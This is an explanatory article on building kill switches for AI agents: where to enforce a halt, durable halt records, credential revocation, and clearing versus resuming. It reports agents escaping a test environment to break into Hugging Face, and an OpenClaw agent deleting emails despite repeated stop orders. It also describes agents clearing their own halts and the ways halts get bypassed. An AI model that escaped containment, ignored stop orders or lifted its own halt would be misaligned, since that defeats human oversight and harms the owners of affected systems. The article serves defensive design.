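# Kill switches for AI agents: how a human veto is stored, triggered and cleared

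## What a halt on an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI model together with the program that runs it and lets it act through tools and accounts. A halt is a state in which a named agent, or a named group of agents, is not allowed to act. Journalists and legislators mostly call this a "kill switch", which USA Today describes as a catch-all phrase for any guardrail that could prevent or disrupt unwanted actions by agents. The button that the phrase brings to mind is the smaller part of a builder's job, because the halt must also reach everything the agent is doing and stay in force until the right person ends it.

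The need for a way to halt AI agents became urgent in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Perez, *The Law of Stop*, 2026). Two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, two members of the US Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act (IT Brew, *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*).

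### The parts of an agent

The model at the centre of an agent takes in text and puts out text. The rest is the agent program, ordinary software that calls the model and carries out the actions specified in its output. Engineers call this program a harness, or scaffolding. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives the popular definition as "agent = model + harness". Three US agencies (the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA) use nearly the same definition in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), where an agent typically consists of at least one generative model and scaffolding software that equips it with tools.

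A tool is an operation that the program offers to the model, such as searching a database, sending an email or paying a bill. Many tools need a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets a principal use an account or service. A principal is any identity, human or machine, that a system recognises and grants permissions to.

Suppose an online shop puts an agent in charge of refunds. The agent runs as three workers, which are copies of the same program running in parallel, each with its own conversation with the model. Each worker can issue up to 30 refunds a minute, of up to $200 each, so together they can issue up to 90 refunds a minute, worth up to $18,000.

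To issue a refund, the agent program first gathers the model's context, which is the text the model works from: the shop's instructions, the customer's complaint, the order record and a list of available tools. The model returns text. If that text contains a tool call (a structured line that names the refund tool, the order and an amount, such as $140), the program finds the line and sends a request to the shop's payment service, along with the credential. The payment service moves the money. The program then adds the service's reply to the context and calls the model again.

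The $140 is only a line of text until the program sends its request. A model's output has no effect on a bank account, a file or a mailbox until other software acts on it. *SkVM* (2026) accordingly places the harness between the model and its operating environment, where the harness dispatches each call. Perez writes that an agent, unlike a chatbot, takes actions instead of only describing them. This is true of the agent as a whole, but only because the program and its credentials turn the model's descriptions into actions.

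Cutting off the model may therefore not stop the agent. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that the model is like an actor and the harness is like the stage and script, so if one company's model becomes unavailable, the harness can switch to another's. Nguyen concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop, because a harness may be 20 or 30 lines of code and can run anywhere. This seems right for an agent that a stranger runs on unknown machines. The shop is better placed, because any copy of its refund agent needs the shop's credential to pay anybody, whichever model it uses.

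### Why an instruction to stop is only a request

Suppose the refund agent begins to pay claims it should reject, and a manager adds "stop issuing refunds" to its prompt, the instructions that the program places in the context. The model then produces its next output from text that includes this sentence, which makes another refund less likely, probably much less. But if the model still produces a tool call for a refund, the program will carry it out, because nothing in the program has changed.

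This can go wrong in ordinary ways. Each worker has its own context, so the manager has to send the instruction to all three. In a long exchange, the program may drop the instruction from the context along with other old text. Customers' messages also enter the same context as the manager's, so a complaint that includes the words "the refund freeze is over" may be enough to undo the order. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) treats this openness to manipulation as the main limitation of safety rules that exist only in a prompt. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), discussing models that give plausible but false answers, calls a polite instruction the weakest control.

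A halt takes effect after the model requests a tool call but before the call runs. Software between the model's output and the money checks whether the agent is halted and, if so, refuses the request, whatever the model has written. Many agent frameworks already support such a check through hooks, small routines that run just before each tool call. *Designing for Doubt* gives two reasons why hooks work where prompts fail: they run in the program, where no text in the context can change them, and they run on every call.

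A hook still sits inside the agent program, so an agent that can edit its own files, or start a second program without the hook, could bypass it. The check is stronger at an enforcement point, a component outside the agent that looks for a halt and, if it finds one, refuses the action. For the shop, this could be the payment service itself or a gateway in front of it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly asks developers for shutdown mechanisms that operate outside the agent's reasoning loop and that the agent cannot tamper with.

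The manager should probably still send the instruction, because an agent that follows it can finish a half-written reply and list the claims still open. An abrupt refusal by the payment service would not achieve that. But the shop cannot rely on the instruction. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues that even a convincing instruction to stop is worth little if the agent can keep using its tools.

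### Refusals, approvals and deletions

A model refuses when it answers a request with an explanation and no tool call. Whether it refuses depends on the request and its wording, so rewording a refused request may get it through. Companies and research groups emphasized this weakness in their advice to NIST on securing agents. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), one filing cited attacks that adapt to a model's defences and get past them more than 90% of the time. Perplexity, the Frontier Model Forum, Elastic and CrowdStrike all argued for at least one deterministic layer of enforcement outside the model, one that applies a fixed rule and gives the same answer every time.

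A halt also differs from a refusal because it applies regardless of a request's merits. During a halt, the refund agent cannot pay even a customer the shop clearly owes money. This drawback is a reason to make halts easy to end properly.

An approval step holds each action until a human approves it. USA Today's account of kill switches covers both approval steps and revoking an agent's access, but the two suit different jobs. Perez describes a scale of autonomy that runs from tools that only propose actions for a human to approve to systems that run continuously, subject only to a human override. The refund agent is near the continuous end of that scale. A single reviewer approving 90 refunds a minute would have two-thirds of a second for each, and would soon be clicking yes to everything. A halt blocks all refunds until somebody ends it, so nobody has to decide on each one.

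Unlike a halt, deleting the agent does not forbid it from acting. If a colleague reinstalls the program the next morning, the payment service will have no instruction to refuse its requests. Deletion may also destroy the logs that the shop needs to find out why the agent paid bad claims. A halt leaves the agent and its records in place, but it does not undo the agent's past actions. Recovering refunds it has already paid is a separate job.

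### The emergency stop and its reset

Factory engineers worked out much of this for machines. The international standard *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) sets out how an emergency stop must behave. A single human action must be enough to trigger it, and the design must not require that person to weigh the consequences first. The stop then overrides every other function in every operating mode, without impairing protective functions such as the release of trapped people. It stays in force until a person deliberately resets it by hand, and until then no start command may affect the operations it stopped. The standard also requires that "the reset shall not initiate machine start up", so somebody has to start the machine by a separate action.

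ISO (1996) already contained the override, and its diagram showed that the machinery "can be restarted" only after the reset. Under the 2006 edition of ISO's *Safety of machinery*, a person could reset the stop only where somebody had triggered it.

The same scheme applies to agents, using three terms. Triggering a halt puts it in force. Clearing a halt ends it, which allows the agent to return to work but does not restart it. Resuming starts the agent again after the halt is cleared. NIST, NSA and CISA likewise treat shutting down unwanted activity and resuming an agent's work as separate practices, and they want operators to verify and strengthen containment before the agent resumes. If clearing the halt on the refund agent also restarted it, all three workers would start again at once, issuing up to $18,000 a minute in refunds, before anyone had checked that the repair worked.

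Under ISO 13850, an emergency stop also complements other safeguards and never replaces them. The shop still needs its $200 limit and ordinary checks on claims.

A halt on an AI agent differs from the stop button on a machine such as a metal press because the agent may be able to release it. The halt is stored as an entry in a database or a file, called the halt record, which lists who is halted, who imposed the halt, when, why and how widely it applies. Any principal with permission to change that entry can lift the halt, and an agent is a principal. Perez observes that a train resists stopping only through momentum, whereas a sufficiently capable agent can model the mechanism meant to stop it and act to defeat it. Agents therefore require a stricter kind of halt, the human veto, which a human imposes and no machine principal can overturn. Some designers call it a sovereign veto.

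### Four ways a halt can fail

A halt may not reach all of an agent's workers. If the manager halts the refund agent and the halt stops two workers but misses the third, the shop keeps losing up to $6,000 a minute while the manager's screen shows that the halt succeeded. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a hypothetical military version, in which an operator suspends a logistics system's authority to redirect shipments. The main interface confirms the order, but a delegated agent keeps issuing changes through a separate service. Participants in a NIST workshop raised the same problem about real systems. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, they warned that isolating one machine may not be enough when an agent has access to several tools and connected services.

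The halt may also be lost. If the workers hold it only in memory, a crash or a routine software update erases it, and they start again with no record of it. A restart at two in the morning that nobody notices until eight could cost as much as $6.48 million. The halt record therefore has to be durable, meaning that it is kept in storage that survives crashes, restarts and new deployments. The enforcement point also has to fail closed, refusing the action whenever it cannot read the record. Vendors have begun to sell protection against restarts as a feature. The kill switch that the security company CrowdStrike launched in November 2026 terminates agents, prevents them from restarting and cuts off their network access, according to The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents*.

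The wrong person could also lift the halt. A colleague on the night shift might see a growing queue of angry customers and lift the halt, unaware that the manager suspected fraud. An intruder with a stolen password could do the same maliciously. Guarding against both requires authentication, which proves who is asking, and authorization, which checks that this person may do what they ask. A secure login alone would not stop the colleague, who would pass authentication.

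Last, the agent may lift the halt itself, which is called a self-clear. It can do this without malice or a plan for survival. An agent told to empty the refund queue, with broad access to the shop's systems, may receive an error message that mentions a halt, find the setting responsible and change it, much as it would correct a wrong file path. It is also a self-clear when another principal lifts the halt on the agent's behalf, such as a second agent or a script that the first one wrote, so the shop needs to do more than bar the refund agent's own account from the halt record.

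## Choosing what the halt has to stop

The refund agent's model runs on one company's servers, its three workers run on another's, and the money moves through a payment service that may belong to a third. Whoever halts the agent must decide which of these to act on. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* notes that the strongest AI systems also run across many computers, so turning off one server does not turn off the system.

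### Six sites of interruption

Perez identifies six sites at which somebody can interrupt a running agent, and none of them stops everything. For the refund agent, they work out as follows:

| Site | What a halt there achieves | What survives it | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | It produces no new output | Tool calls it has already produced | The model provider |
| Interfaces to tools and services | The agent loses the use of a tool | The program, which may retry or find another tool | The shop |
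| The program's server | The workers on that server stop | Copies that somebody starts elsewhere | The shop or its cloud provider |
| The model's servers | The model answers no requests | The program, with tool calls under way | The model provider |
| The processors | Operators lose access to the hardware | Chips that operators already have, since export controls govern only who acquires them | The chip maker or a regulator |
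| The power supply | The local equipment goes dead | Every effect on other systems; the logs may not survive | The utility or data centre |

Stopping the model may not stop actions it has already requested. Suppose the model provider suspends the shop's account just after a worker has received a tool call for a $140 refund. The worker already has the text it needs, so it sends the request and the customer gets the money. A single refund is a small loss, but a model can also write a script that works through the whole queue of claims. Once the program has started that script, the script will keep paying refunds without further calls to the model.

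Shutting down the workers' server would also stop the script, if it runs there. But cloud platforms commonly restart a program that has stopped, and anyone with a copy of the program and its credential can start it on another machine.

The shop has no direct control over the model's servers, the processors or the power supply, and it would rarely want to shut them down anyway. Shutting down the model's servers would cut off the provider's other customers. Cutting the power could corrupt the logs and would not recall any refunds already sent.

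Halts built into processors are mostly still proposals. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, suggested that advanced chips should need an operating licence, a digital key that somebody has to keep renewing. Perez points out that this reverses the default, because a chip stops without a renewal instead of running until somebody orders a stop. According to Axios, versions of the technology exist, but the think tank believes they need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. An ordinary shop won't be fitting such chips, but it can apply the same default to its agent's credentials by letting them expire quickly.

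The list of six sites is incomplete. Perez adds the channel that agents working in groups use to exchange messages. The refund workers may have such a channel if they take claims from a shared queue.

### The check belongs where actions leave the agent

The tool interfaces are the best place for the enforcement point among the sites that the shop controls. The refund agent can lose the shop's money only by getting a request to the payment service, whichever model wrote the tool call and whichever machine sent it. If the payment service refuses all requests from a halted agent, it also refuses those from a worker the manager forgot and a copy that a cloud platform restarted overnight. A check at the model or the server would need a complete list of the models and servers in use.

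The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-known example of a stop at the receiving end. According to Perez, the company's defenders shut the intruders out without knowing where they came from, and OpenAI did not establish that the agents were its own until four days later. Hugging Face therefore could not have asked anyone to switch off the model or shut down the servers, but refusing the agents' actions where they arrived was enough to protect it. Only OpenAI could halt the agents themselves, and in principle the agents could have moved on to another target in the meantime.

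If another company runs the payment service, the shop may be unable to add a check inside it. The shop can instead put a gateway in front of the service, a program that relays the agent's requests and refuses them during a halt. This works only if the gateway holds the payment credential, the agent program never has it, and the payment service accepts the agent's refunds only from the gateway. Otherwise the agent program could bypass the gateway and send its requests directly.

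Okta, which sells systems for managing logins and permissions, has a design of this kind. Its April datasheet (Okta, 2026) describes an Agent Gateway that verifies the agent, controls which tools it can use and holds the credentials "so the agent never touches them". In September, Releasebot's *Okta for AI Agents Updates & Release Notes* (2026) still listed the product as "GA soon", meaning it was not yet generally available. MintMCP has a gateway for tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Its kill switch rejects every tool call sent through the gateway, and open sessions fail on their next request.

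Not every product called a kill switch acts at this point. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company that sells gateways for business software, has one called Agent Kill Switch. MuleSoft's *How to see every AI agent in your enterprise* claims that enforcement reaches the credential and identity layer, and Axios reports that the product blocks any credentials the agent needs. The setup instructions in MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* describe something narrower. An administrator adds a policy to each model proxy (a relay between agents and a model), and the policy blocks any agent that someone has quarantined. It works only on gateways that the customer manages itself, and only at proxies that have the policy.

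Cutting an agent off from its model in this way stops new decisions, but it does not stop tool calls and scripts already under way, or block any model that the agent can reach without the proxy. MuleSoft lists its tool controls separately, including a policy that allows or blocks particular tools. A shop that bought the kill switch to stop refunds would also need such a policy.

The refund agent also emails customers and changes order records. Each of these actions needs its own check or must pass through the same gateway. An agent with a command line and open internet access can act in too many ways to list, so the enforcement point must surround the machine it runs on. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) mentions an NVIDIA platform that confines each agent to an isolated environment and can use separate hardware to quarantine an agent that tries to leave.

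### Credentials that outlive the halt

Many services accept a request without consulting any other system. The agent first proves its identity to an authorization server, which issues a token, a signed digital pass with an expiry time. A payment service then checks the signature and expiry time itself before it pays. This is fast and works even when the authorization server is down, but the payment service is not notified when somebody withdraws the agent's access. GDP Labs' *Agent Lifecycle* lists this among the common pitfalls of shutting an agent out and recommends short-lived tokens.

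Suppose the refund agent's tokens last 60 minutes and each worker got a new one just before the halt. If the halt only prevents workers from getting new tokens, three workers each issuing 30 refunds a minute can still issue 5,400 refunds, worth up to $1.08 million, before their tokens expire. If the tokens are on average halfway to expiry, the figures are 2,700 refunds and $540,000. Five-minute tokens would reduce the worst case to 450 refunds and $90,000, which is still a large loss after a halt.

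The shop could have the payment service check every token with the authorization server, but this would slow payments somewhat and give them a new way to fail. Alternatively, the enforcement point could check the halt record before each refund and refuse the request if the agent is listed, even if its token is valid. I think the second design is better for any shop that needs a halt record anyway, because the same check covers every token the agent holds.

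*Revocation and Kill-Switch Semantics* (2026), a draft specification from the private initiative AEGIS, similarly requires that a revoked credential not work for any action that has not yet taken effect. The draft allows a kill switch at most 60 seconds to reach every enforcement point. In that time, the shop could still issue up to 90 refunds, or $18,000.

Okta's documents show how easily an administrator could stop halfway through shutting down an agent. The April datasheet advertises "an instant kill switch to prevent new token requests and future authorizations", and according to Okta's *AI agents*, a deactivated agent cannot authenticate or connect to resources. But as of June 2026, Okta's support article instructs administrators to disable the agent's record, the linked application and the authorization server by hand. Even then, existing tokens remain valid until they expire or an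 administrator revokes them. Disabling the authorization server may also cut off other agents that get their tokens from it.

In a separate announcement, Okta promises that its Universal Logout feature can instantly revoke all of an agent's access tokens. This is consistent with the support article if somebody has to trigger the revocation as a further step. Revocation may also depend on the application the agent is connected to. In its November 12 release notes, Okta (2026) announces that an application called Suppleo "now supports Universal Logout", which suggests that others do not. The new features listed in those notes do not include an automatic kill switch for agents.

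An agent may have several ways to get an access token. Microsoft documents separate policies in its Entra identity service for blocking an agent's own identity, a user account that belongs to an agent, and people's sign-ins to agents. An organization that blocks only the agent's own identity could leave the agent's user account working.

The refund agent should also have a payment credential that nobody else uses. If it shares one with the customer service desk, revoking the credential stops staff from paying refunds by hand, and a manager who knows this will hesitate to revoke it.

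### How much to halt

MuleSoft advertises four scopes for its kill switch: a single request, a session, one agent instance, or a tenant (a customer's entire account). The setup instructions cover only halting an agent.

Refusing a single request makes sense when one refund looks wrong but the agent otherwise behaves well. Halting a session, which for the refund agent is one conversation with one customer, makes sense when that customer's messages have manipulated the model. But the customer may try again in a new conversation, and under the AEGIS draft, an agent that loses a session may open another if it still has the authority.

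If the fault lies in the prompt or the model, all three workers probably share it, so the halt has to cover the whole agent. MuleSoft looks for an exact match between an agent's identifier and its list of blocked identifiers, so if the workers have separate identifiers, the manager must block all three.

Halting the whole account is for emergencies when nobody knows which agent is responsible. It can be very disruptive. MintMCP's switch, for example, blocks people as well as agents from using tools through the gateway.

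MuleSoft argues for sizing the halt to the incident, so that stopping one rogue agent does not also stop twelve healthy ones. This is good advice when the manager knows the cause. When the cause is unclear, the refund agent's figures support starting with a wide halt and narrowing it later, because an unnecessary hour-long halt delays some customers' refunds, while failing to stop one worker can cost $6,000 a minute.

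### Sub-agents and delegated authority

A halt can cover more than one agent but less than the whole account by stopping an agent and all the sub-agents working under it. Suppose the refund agent asks a claims checker to examine photographs of damaged goods, and the claims checker asks a courier agent to look up deliveries. Each delegation passes on some authority, such as permission to read the shop's orders. If the manager halts only the refund agent, its sub-agents may keep working with the authority it gave them.

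AEGIS requires revocation to apply all the way down this chain. When the refund agent loses its authority, the claims checker and the courier agent further down lose any permissions that derive from it. Sub-agents keep permissions they received independently. The courier agent, for example, may also serve the shop's delivery department, and this exception lets that work continue.

The exception leaves a gap in a halt, though. If the claims checker has its own permission to issue store credit, and the refund agent has already told it to compensate 200 customers, it can carry on after the refund agent is halted. The manager therefore needs a way to halt both the sub-agents' borrowed permissions and the work they do for the refund agent. One way is to label every request with the whole chain, from the courier agent back to the refund agent and the person it works for, and to refuse the request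 if any agent or person in that chain is under a halt. AEGIS also proposes a halt on everything acting for a particular principal, which would stop agents the manager did not know existed.

None of this works unless the shop records who delegated what to whom. Okta released a feature for tracking these chains in early access on July 30, according to its *New AI release highlights* (2026). The choice of command also matters. In GDP Labs' system, suspending an agent blocks new delegations, while revoking it is permanent and affects every chain that includes it, so a manager who suspends the refund agent should not assume that its sub-agents have stopped.

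### Immediate and controlled stops

An agent may be partway through a task when the halt arrives. Machine builders have the same problem, and IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, gives them a choice of stop categories. Perez explains that category 0 removes the machine's power immediately, while category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop first. A controlled stop is essential in a chemical plant, where an abrupt halt can release heat, pressure or toxic gas that the running process contained.

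Refusing an agent's actions and revoking its credentials is the equivalent of removing its power. MuleSoft offers a similar choice between a hard stop, which cuts traffic instantly, and a soft stop, which lets work in progress finish.

To issue a refund, the worker sends a request to the payment service, which moves the money. The worker then records the refund in the order database and emails the customer. If a hard stop falls after the payment but before the record, the database still shows the claim as unpaid, and the agent may pay the same customer again when it resumes. The shop can guard against this by giving each refund a unique number, so that the payment service recognises a repeated request and does not pay twice. It should also compare the database with the payment service's records before anybody relies on either.

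A soft stop avoids the mismatch, but it lets the refunds in progress go through, and those may be the fraudulent ones. The cost depends on what the shop counts as in progress. If it counts only refunds that workers have started, and each worker handles one at a time, at most three go through, worth up to $600 in total. If it counts every claim in a queue of 400, paying them could cost $80,000.

The sensible compromise is for the payment service to refuse new refunds immediately, as in a category 0 stop, while the workers get a minute or so to record what they have already paid, as in category 1. The shop then revokes the workers' remaining access. AEGIS likewise requires a payment request to fail if it has reached the gateway but has not yet taken effect, while a completed action stands and goes into the record.

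Scheduled jobs are easier to miss. The agent may have set up a job to retry failed refunds at two in the morning, and the shop's scheduler will run it under the scheduler's identity, long after the workers have stopped. The enforcement point can link the job to the agent only if the scheduler attaches the agent's name.

The halt also has to cover queued messages. A worker may have left a batch of refund requests for another program to send to the payment service. The shop should hold these requests rather than delete them, because some are legitimate. The AEGIS draft requires a queued action to be checked again against the agent's current permissions before it proceeds. Sent emails cannot be recalled, so if the agent has promised a customer $140, a member of staff has to decide whether to honour the promise.

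### A safe state for the refund agent

The EU's AI Act requires certain systems to halt "in a safe state" without defining one, Perez notes, so builders have to write their own definition. The refund agent is in a safe state when all of the following are true:

- The payment service refuses every refund that comes from the agent, its sub-agents, its scheduled jobs or its queued messages.
- Every refund it began appears in the records as either paid or unpaid, and staff have a list of any that they cannot yet classify.
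- Its tokens have expired or no longer work, and it cannot obtain new ones.
- Its logs, its conversations with the model and its unfinished claims are intact.
- Staff can still pay refunds from their own accounts.

The order of the steps matters too. The shop should block payments first, then hold the queues and scheduled jobs, and copy the logs before it shuts down the workers' server. Shutting down the server first could destroy the only record of what the workers were doing, and a queued refund could still go through.

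Halting refunds does little harm beyond annoying customers whose payments are late. An agent moving a company's records to a new database needs a different definition of a halt, because stopping halfway could leave some orders in the old system and some in the new. Its builder has to decide beforehand whether a halt should make the agent revert to the old database or let it finish the move.

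## Storing the halt so that it survives a restart

The refund agent stays in a safe state only while its halt remains in force. Software restarts more often than people expect, because workers crash, engineers install updates, and cloud platforms move programs to other machines. Whether the halt survives these events depends on where the shop stores it. The shop could store it in the model's context, the memory of the running program, a file on the worker's machine, or a database that all the machines share. It could also disable the agent's identity and treat that as the halt.

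### The OpenClaw inbox case

The model's context is the least durable of these places, as Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, found in February 2026. Yue had connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and takes orders through messaging apps. She asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". Yue wrote that this had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent lost the instruction (post reproduced in Willison, 2026).

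When a conversation nears the maximum length the model can take in, the agent program compacts it by replacing the older part with a summary. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes this process in OpenClaw, where a model summarises everything except the most recent exchanges, and each later compaction folds new exchanges into the previous summary. An instruction left out of the first summary is therefore unlikely to come back unless somebody repeats it.

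The agent began deleting emails. Yue's screenshot shows her asking at 6:00 pm what it was doing, then ordering it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03, while it kept running deletion commands. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she stopped it by killing all the processes there.

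The evidence for this case is Yue's own posts and screenshots, which are also the source for Krebs on Security (2026) and Ahmed's *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (2026). Windows Central reports hundreds of deleted emails, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete them. Yue was unsure of the full cause. She had removed the "be proactive" instructions from the agent's files beforehand, but thought she might have missed something. Still, the outline of her story is easy to believe, because she was a safety specialist admitting to what she called a rookie mistake.

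A later experiment makes her explanation more credible. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent tools to list, read and delete emails, asked it for suggestions and told it not to act without permission. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, when prompted only to carry on, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The summary had kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those and in 28 of the other 75, so the lost instruction explains most of the deletions. But when the researchers repeated the instruction straight after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions.

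That experiment used a single open-weight model, but larger commercial models lose instructions too. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. The goal and the agents' progress survived because the agents could reread their files on disk, whereas the rules existed only in the context. The figures come from two programs, and an agent does not necessarily break a rule that its summary omits, but for a halt, losing the rule is already a failure.

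Saving the instruction outside the conversation helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will obey it. Wang and colleagues had a small model pick out standing instructions from the user's messages and add them to every summary. This preserved over 90% of them, compared with an average of 17% for ordinary compaction. In multiple-choice tests, the agents then chose the permitted action 93% to 96% of the time. Those rates may be good enough for a preference about tone, but not for a halt on payments.

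Yue's agent made a similar repair after the deletions. It apologised and reported that it had written the approval rule into its memory. A rule stored there can survive compaction, but the model can still fail to follow it.

### Why a killed process comes back

Killing the processes worked for Yue, but it often stops a program for only a few seconds. Servers usually run under a service manager, such as systemd on Linux or launchd on a Mac, which restarts the programs it is configured to keep running whenever they exit. This keeps refunds moving after an overnight crash. But the service manager treats a killed worker like a crashed one, so if a halt consists only of killing the process and the worker comes back after ten seconds, the halt has prevented only five refunds.

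Agent products can include tools that restart them automatically. According to OpenClaw's documentation, quitting the app does not stop its background program, because launchd keeps that program running. For Macs on which launchd gives up after a series of crashes, OpenClaw offers a script that restarts the program whenever it is not running. Such a script will also restart a program that someone stopped deliberately, unless it checks for a halt.

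In Nous Research's Hermes Agent, a second copy of the background program may be waiting to replace the first. If the second copy finds the first running, it exits with a code that makes the service manager try again after a short delay. When somebody kills the first copy, the second takes over.

A proper stop command is better than killing the process. OpenClaw's stop command gives running work a grace period to finish, cancels whatever remains and schedules no restart. But according to OpenClaw's documentation, one way of stopping the program leaves the restart policy unchanged, and if systemd rejects the stop, the program may start again. On a Mac, OpenClaw has an option that suppresses automatic restarts "until next start". The suppression survives a crash, but any start command lifts it, which ISO 13850 would not allow for an emergency stop.

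Revoking credentials can fail in the same way. Blycha and colleagues note that NVIDIA's OpenShell, which runs agents in isolated environments, issues fresh credentials whenever an environment restarts. This is good security because the old credentials stop working, but a halt that only revoked them would end with the restart.

The shop can leave automatic restarts on. If a worker comes back, the payment gateway can refuse its requests because the halt record still lists the refund agent. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) finds the same principle in industrial emergency stops, where the ability to halt a process is part of its surroundings rather than the process itself.

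### Five places compared

The table shows what happens to a halt in each place.

| Place | Crash | Automatic restart | New deployment | Added worker | Restored backup | Lost network connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's context | Lost unless the program saved the conversation | Lost in any new conversation | Usually lost | Does not apply | Reverts to the saved conversation | Stays, but only as a request |
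| Process memory | Lost | Lost | Lost | Does not apply | Lost | Stays, but no new halt arrives |
| Local file | Survives | Survives on the same disk | Often lost with the old disk | Applies only on the same machine | Reverts to the backup | Stays, but no new halt arrives |
| Shared database | Survives | Survives | Survives | Applies | Reverts to the backup | Unreadable, so the enforcement point must refuse |
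| Disabled identity | Survives | Survives | Survives if the agent keeps its identity | Applies if the worker uses that identity | Reverts if the backup covers the identity service | No new tokens, but old ones may still work |

A local file is a reasonable choice for an agent on one machine. HUMMBL's *Kill Switch*, part of a software library for governing agents, keeps the halt in a file that every agent checks before every action. The halt survives a crash or a reboot, and HUMMBL claims that changing the file stops all the agents in under two seconds. The refund agent could issue three more refunds in that time. But if its workers run on three machines, a file on one won't stop the workers on the other two. Cloud platforms also commonly give a program a new disk with each deployment, so the file is lost.

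A shared database is the best main place for the shop to store the halt. One record covers all three workers, and a fourth if the cloud platform adds one on a busy afternoon. The weak points are restored backups and lost connections, but the shop can guard against both.

Disabling the agent's identity is a good second barrier because it usually depends on a separate system. But tokens already issued may keep working until they expire, and some deployment scripts create a new identity for each release, which nobody has disabled. In a worked example from AEGIS, a revoked identity never becomes active again, and the repaired agent gets a new one. A halt recorded only against the old identity would therefore miss the replacement. The shop should record the halt under a more lasting name, such as "refund agent", and link every identity it issues to that name.

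### The halt record and the three states

AEGIS lists what the record of a revocation must contain: an identifier, the type of target, the target itself, the person who authorized the revocation, the reason and the time it takes effect. A halt record needs a few more fields, because somebody will eventually clear the halt. For the refund agent, it might read:

- **Halt identifier:** H-1042.
- **Target:** the refund agent.
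- **Scope:** all workers, sub-agents, scheduled jobs and queued messages.
- **Imposed by:** the safety officer on duty, under a personal account.
- **Reason:** the agent is paying claims that have no order number.
- **In force from:** 09:00 on 3 March.
- **Status:** active.
- **Version:** 8, because this is the eighth change to the agent's halt status.
- **Cleared by, when and why:** empty until somebody clears the halt.

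A colleague on the night shift can read the reason to learn why the agent is not working. Peryx, software that distributes program packages, has a similar record for blocking a package, and it rejects a blank reason. It shows the reason only to administrators and leaves it out of the security log, which still records who made the change. The shop should do the same, since its reasons may include the names of customers it suspects of fraud.

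The agent cycles through three states in a fixed order: running, halted, cleared, then running again. The states describe what the agent is permitted to do, not whether its program is switched on. A halted agent may have three healthy workers whose refunds the gateway refuses. An agent in the running state stays in that state if a worker crashes.

| State | Refund requests | Somebody triggers a halt | Somebody clears a halt | Somebody resumes the agent | The program restarts |
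|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running | Allowed | Becomes halted | No effect | No effect | Stays running |
| Halted | Refused | Stays halted, with another halt on record | Becomes cleared if no other halt remains | Refused | Stays halted |
| Cleared | Refused | Becomes halted | No effect | Becomes running | Stays cleared |

With the cleared state, clearing the halt does not by itself resume work, just as resetting the emergency stop on a factory machine does not restart it. The workers may have been restarting and retrying refunds throughout the halt, and without this state the first retry after the clear would go through.

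### Why one true/false flag is wrong

The simplest way to store a halt is a single setting, such as "halted: true", but this fails when two people have separate reasons to stop the agent.

Suppose the safety staff halt the refund agent at 09:00 because it is paying claims without order numbers. At 09:20 the finance staff find that some refunds have gone to a bank account they do not recognise, and they halt it too. The flag is already true, so their halt changes nothing. At 11:00 the safety staff fix the order-number check and set the flag to false. The finance staff are still investigating, but no halt remains in force. If somebody resumes the agent and nobody notices for an hour, the shop could pay out up to $1.08 million.

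When each halt has its own record, the safety staff clear only H-1042, and the finance staff's halt, H-1043, keeps the agent halted. The gateway refuses a request if any active halt covers the agent. The same rule works when halts cover different numbers of agents. If the finance director has halted every agent that can make payments, the refund agent stays halted even after someone clears a halt on that agent alone.

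Each halt needs its own identifier, because a count of halts can go wrong when a request is repeated. If the network drops the reply to the finance staff's request, their program may send it again and raise the count to three. After both teams have cleared their halts, the count is still one and the agent remains stuck. Worse, a safety officer who clicks "clear" twice would remove the finance staff's halt as well. With identifiers, a repeated request refers to the same halt as the original. AEGIS requires a repeated revocation to succeed without an error and to leave a note that it was a duplicate.

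Existing products differ in whether a user must specify which halt to lift. LenserFight's *lf kill-switch* gives each platform-wide halt its own identifier, which an administrator uses to lift it. But to lift a halt on a single agent, the user supplies only the agent's name, which does not show whose halt is ending. HUMMBL's switch has one mode for all agents, and its release command asks for a reason and a name but not for a particular halt. That could be adequate for an organization with one person in charge, but not for one with separate safety and finance staff.

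Disabling the agent's identity has the same flaw, because an identity is either enabled or disabled. If the shop disables the identity as a second barrier, it should re-enable it only when the database has no active halts.

### Record first, then notify

When the safety officer presses the stop button, the software behind it should work in this order:

1. It writes the halt record to the database and commits it, which means the record is in storage that survives a power failure.
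2. It waits for the database to confirm the commit, and only then shows the officer that the halt is in force.
3. It notifies the workers, so that they stop taking claims and finish their records.
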